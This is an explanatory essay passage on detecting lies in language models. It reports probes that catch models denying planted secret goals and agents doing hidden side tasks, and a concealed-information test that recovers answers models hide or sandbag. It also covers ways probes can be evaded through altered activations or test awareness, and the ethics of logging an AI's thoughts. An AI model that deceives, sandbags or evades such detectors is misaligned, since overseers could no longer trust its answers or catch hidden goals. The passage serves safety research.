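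In one test, two models with different secret goals both denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. The researchers removed the chain of thought, and the probe caught 94 percent of the lies with a false positive rate of 3 percent and an accuracy index of 0.995. The researchers say the probe works well in a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. They also tested probes on agents with a hidden side task. The strongest probe had an index of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

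The results from Hollinsworth and colleagues are the strongest evidence so far that a probe can detect lies unlike those it trained on. Accuracy kept rising as they added training data, which suggests that earlier probes failed partly because they had trained on too few kinds of lie. But most of the conversations are artificial, few include a chain of thought, and researchers planted the secret goals. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a 3 percent false positive rate would mean that only about one alarm in 320 was correct, so a developer would need a stricter threshold.

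### A concealed information test for models

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) borrows directly from the concealed information test. A model may give a wrong answer because it is hiding the right one or because it never learned it. To tell which, Dingeto shows the model a multiple-choice question and looks for an option it recognises.

Dingeto first takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and averages the difference between the activations at the correct option and those at the wrong ones. This gives a direction for recognition. On a new question, the model seems to recognise the option that scores highest along this direction. Unlike the examiner in the human test, who must already know the true detail, the examiner here can find a hidden answer without knowing it, as long as it is among the options.

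Across eight models told to conceal their knowledge, the method found the right answer 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it did so 28 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, since each question had four options. The signal also remained when researchers trained a model to do badly on purpose. It fell to the level of unknown questions after training meant to erase dangerous knowledge, so the method could help check whether such training has worked.

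When Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations for a wrong option, the model picked that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. This experiment, which could not be done on a human suspect, suggests that the model uses the signal to choose its answer. The probe is therefore less likely to be detecting an irrelevant side effect.

### How testing a model differs from testing a person

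A polygraph records only a few bodily signals, but anyone with a model's files can record every activation. Outsiders usually can't do this with commercial models because the companies keep the files private. Activations are also much easier to record than to interpret.

A model can repeat the same test without getting tired, which is what Lorne Semrau's examiner blamed for a failed scan. Researchers can also change one word and see what difference it makes. Repeating an identical test adds no new evidence, though, because it reproduces any mistake in the first result.

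Researchers can also copy a model, teach one copy a secret, and leave another unchanged, which gives them a comparison that no study of human suspects has. They can apply a working detector to every copy in use, but if one copy can deceive it, so can all the others.

A person can refuse a polygraph, hold their breath or move in a scanner, but a probe can read a model's activity during its ordinary work without the model's cooperation. Dingeto accepts that a model trained to disguise its recognition could still defeat the test, and cites work in which attackers changed a model's activations so that probes detected nothing while the harmful behaviour continued. Cundy and Gleave found that using a lie detector to help train a model can make it more honest or unintentionally teach it to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

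A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and lie more clumsily than it would in use. Laboratory tests would then underestimate the detector's error rate, for a reason that doesn't apply to volunteers in a mock theft.

### Whether inspection needs a model's consent

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the ethics of "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of what an AI system believes and wants. Doing this to people without their consent would violate their privacy and be unethical. Few people think current AI systems have a right to privacy, because the standard view is that they aren't conscious and don't matter for their own sake.

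Chalmers thinks this could change. If AI systems eventually become conscious and capable of fully rational reflection, they would arguably have a moral status and rights similar to those of humans, and logging their thoughts might violate their privacy. He thinks people would have to weigh any violation against the benefits to humans, such as preventing the harms that developers hope lie detectors will catch. He also doubts that inspection could guarantee safety, because a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade it.

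A record of an AI system's thoughts can reveal what users told it, so reading one can already intrude on their privacy. Those users could be asked for consent now, whether or not the system itself turns out to have privacy interests.
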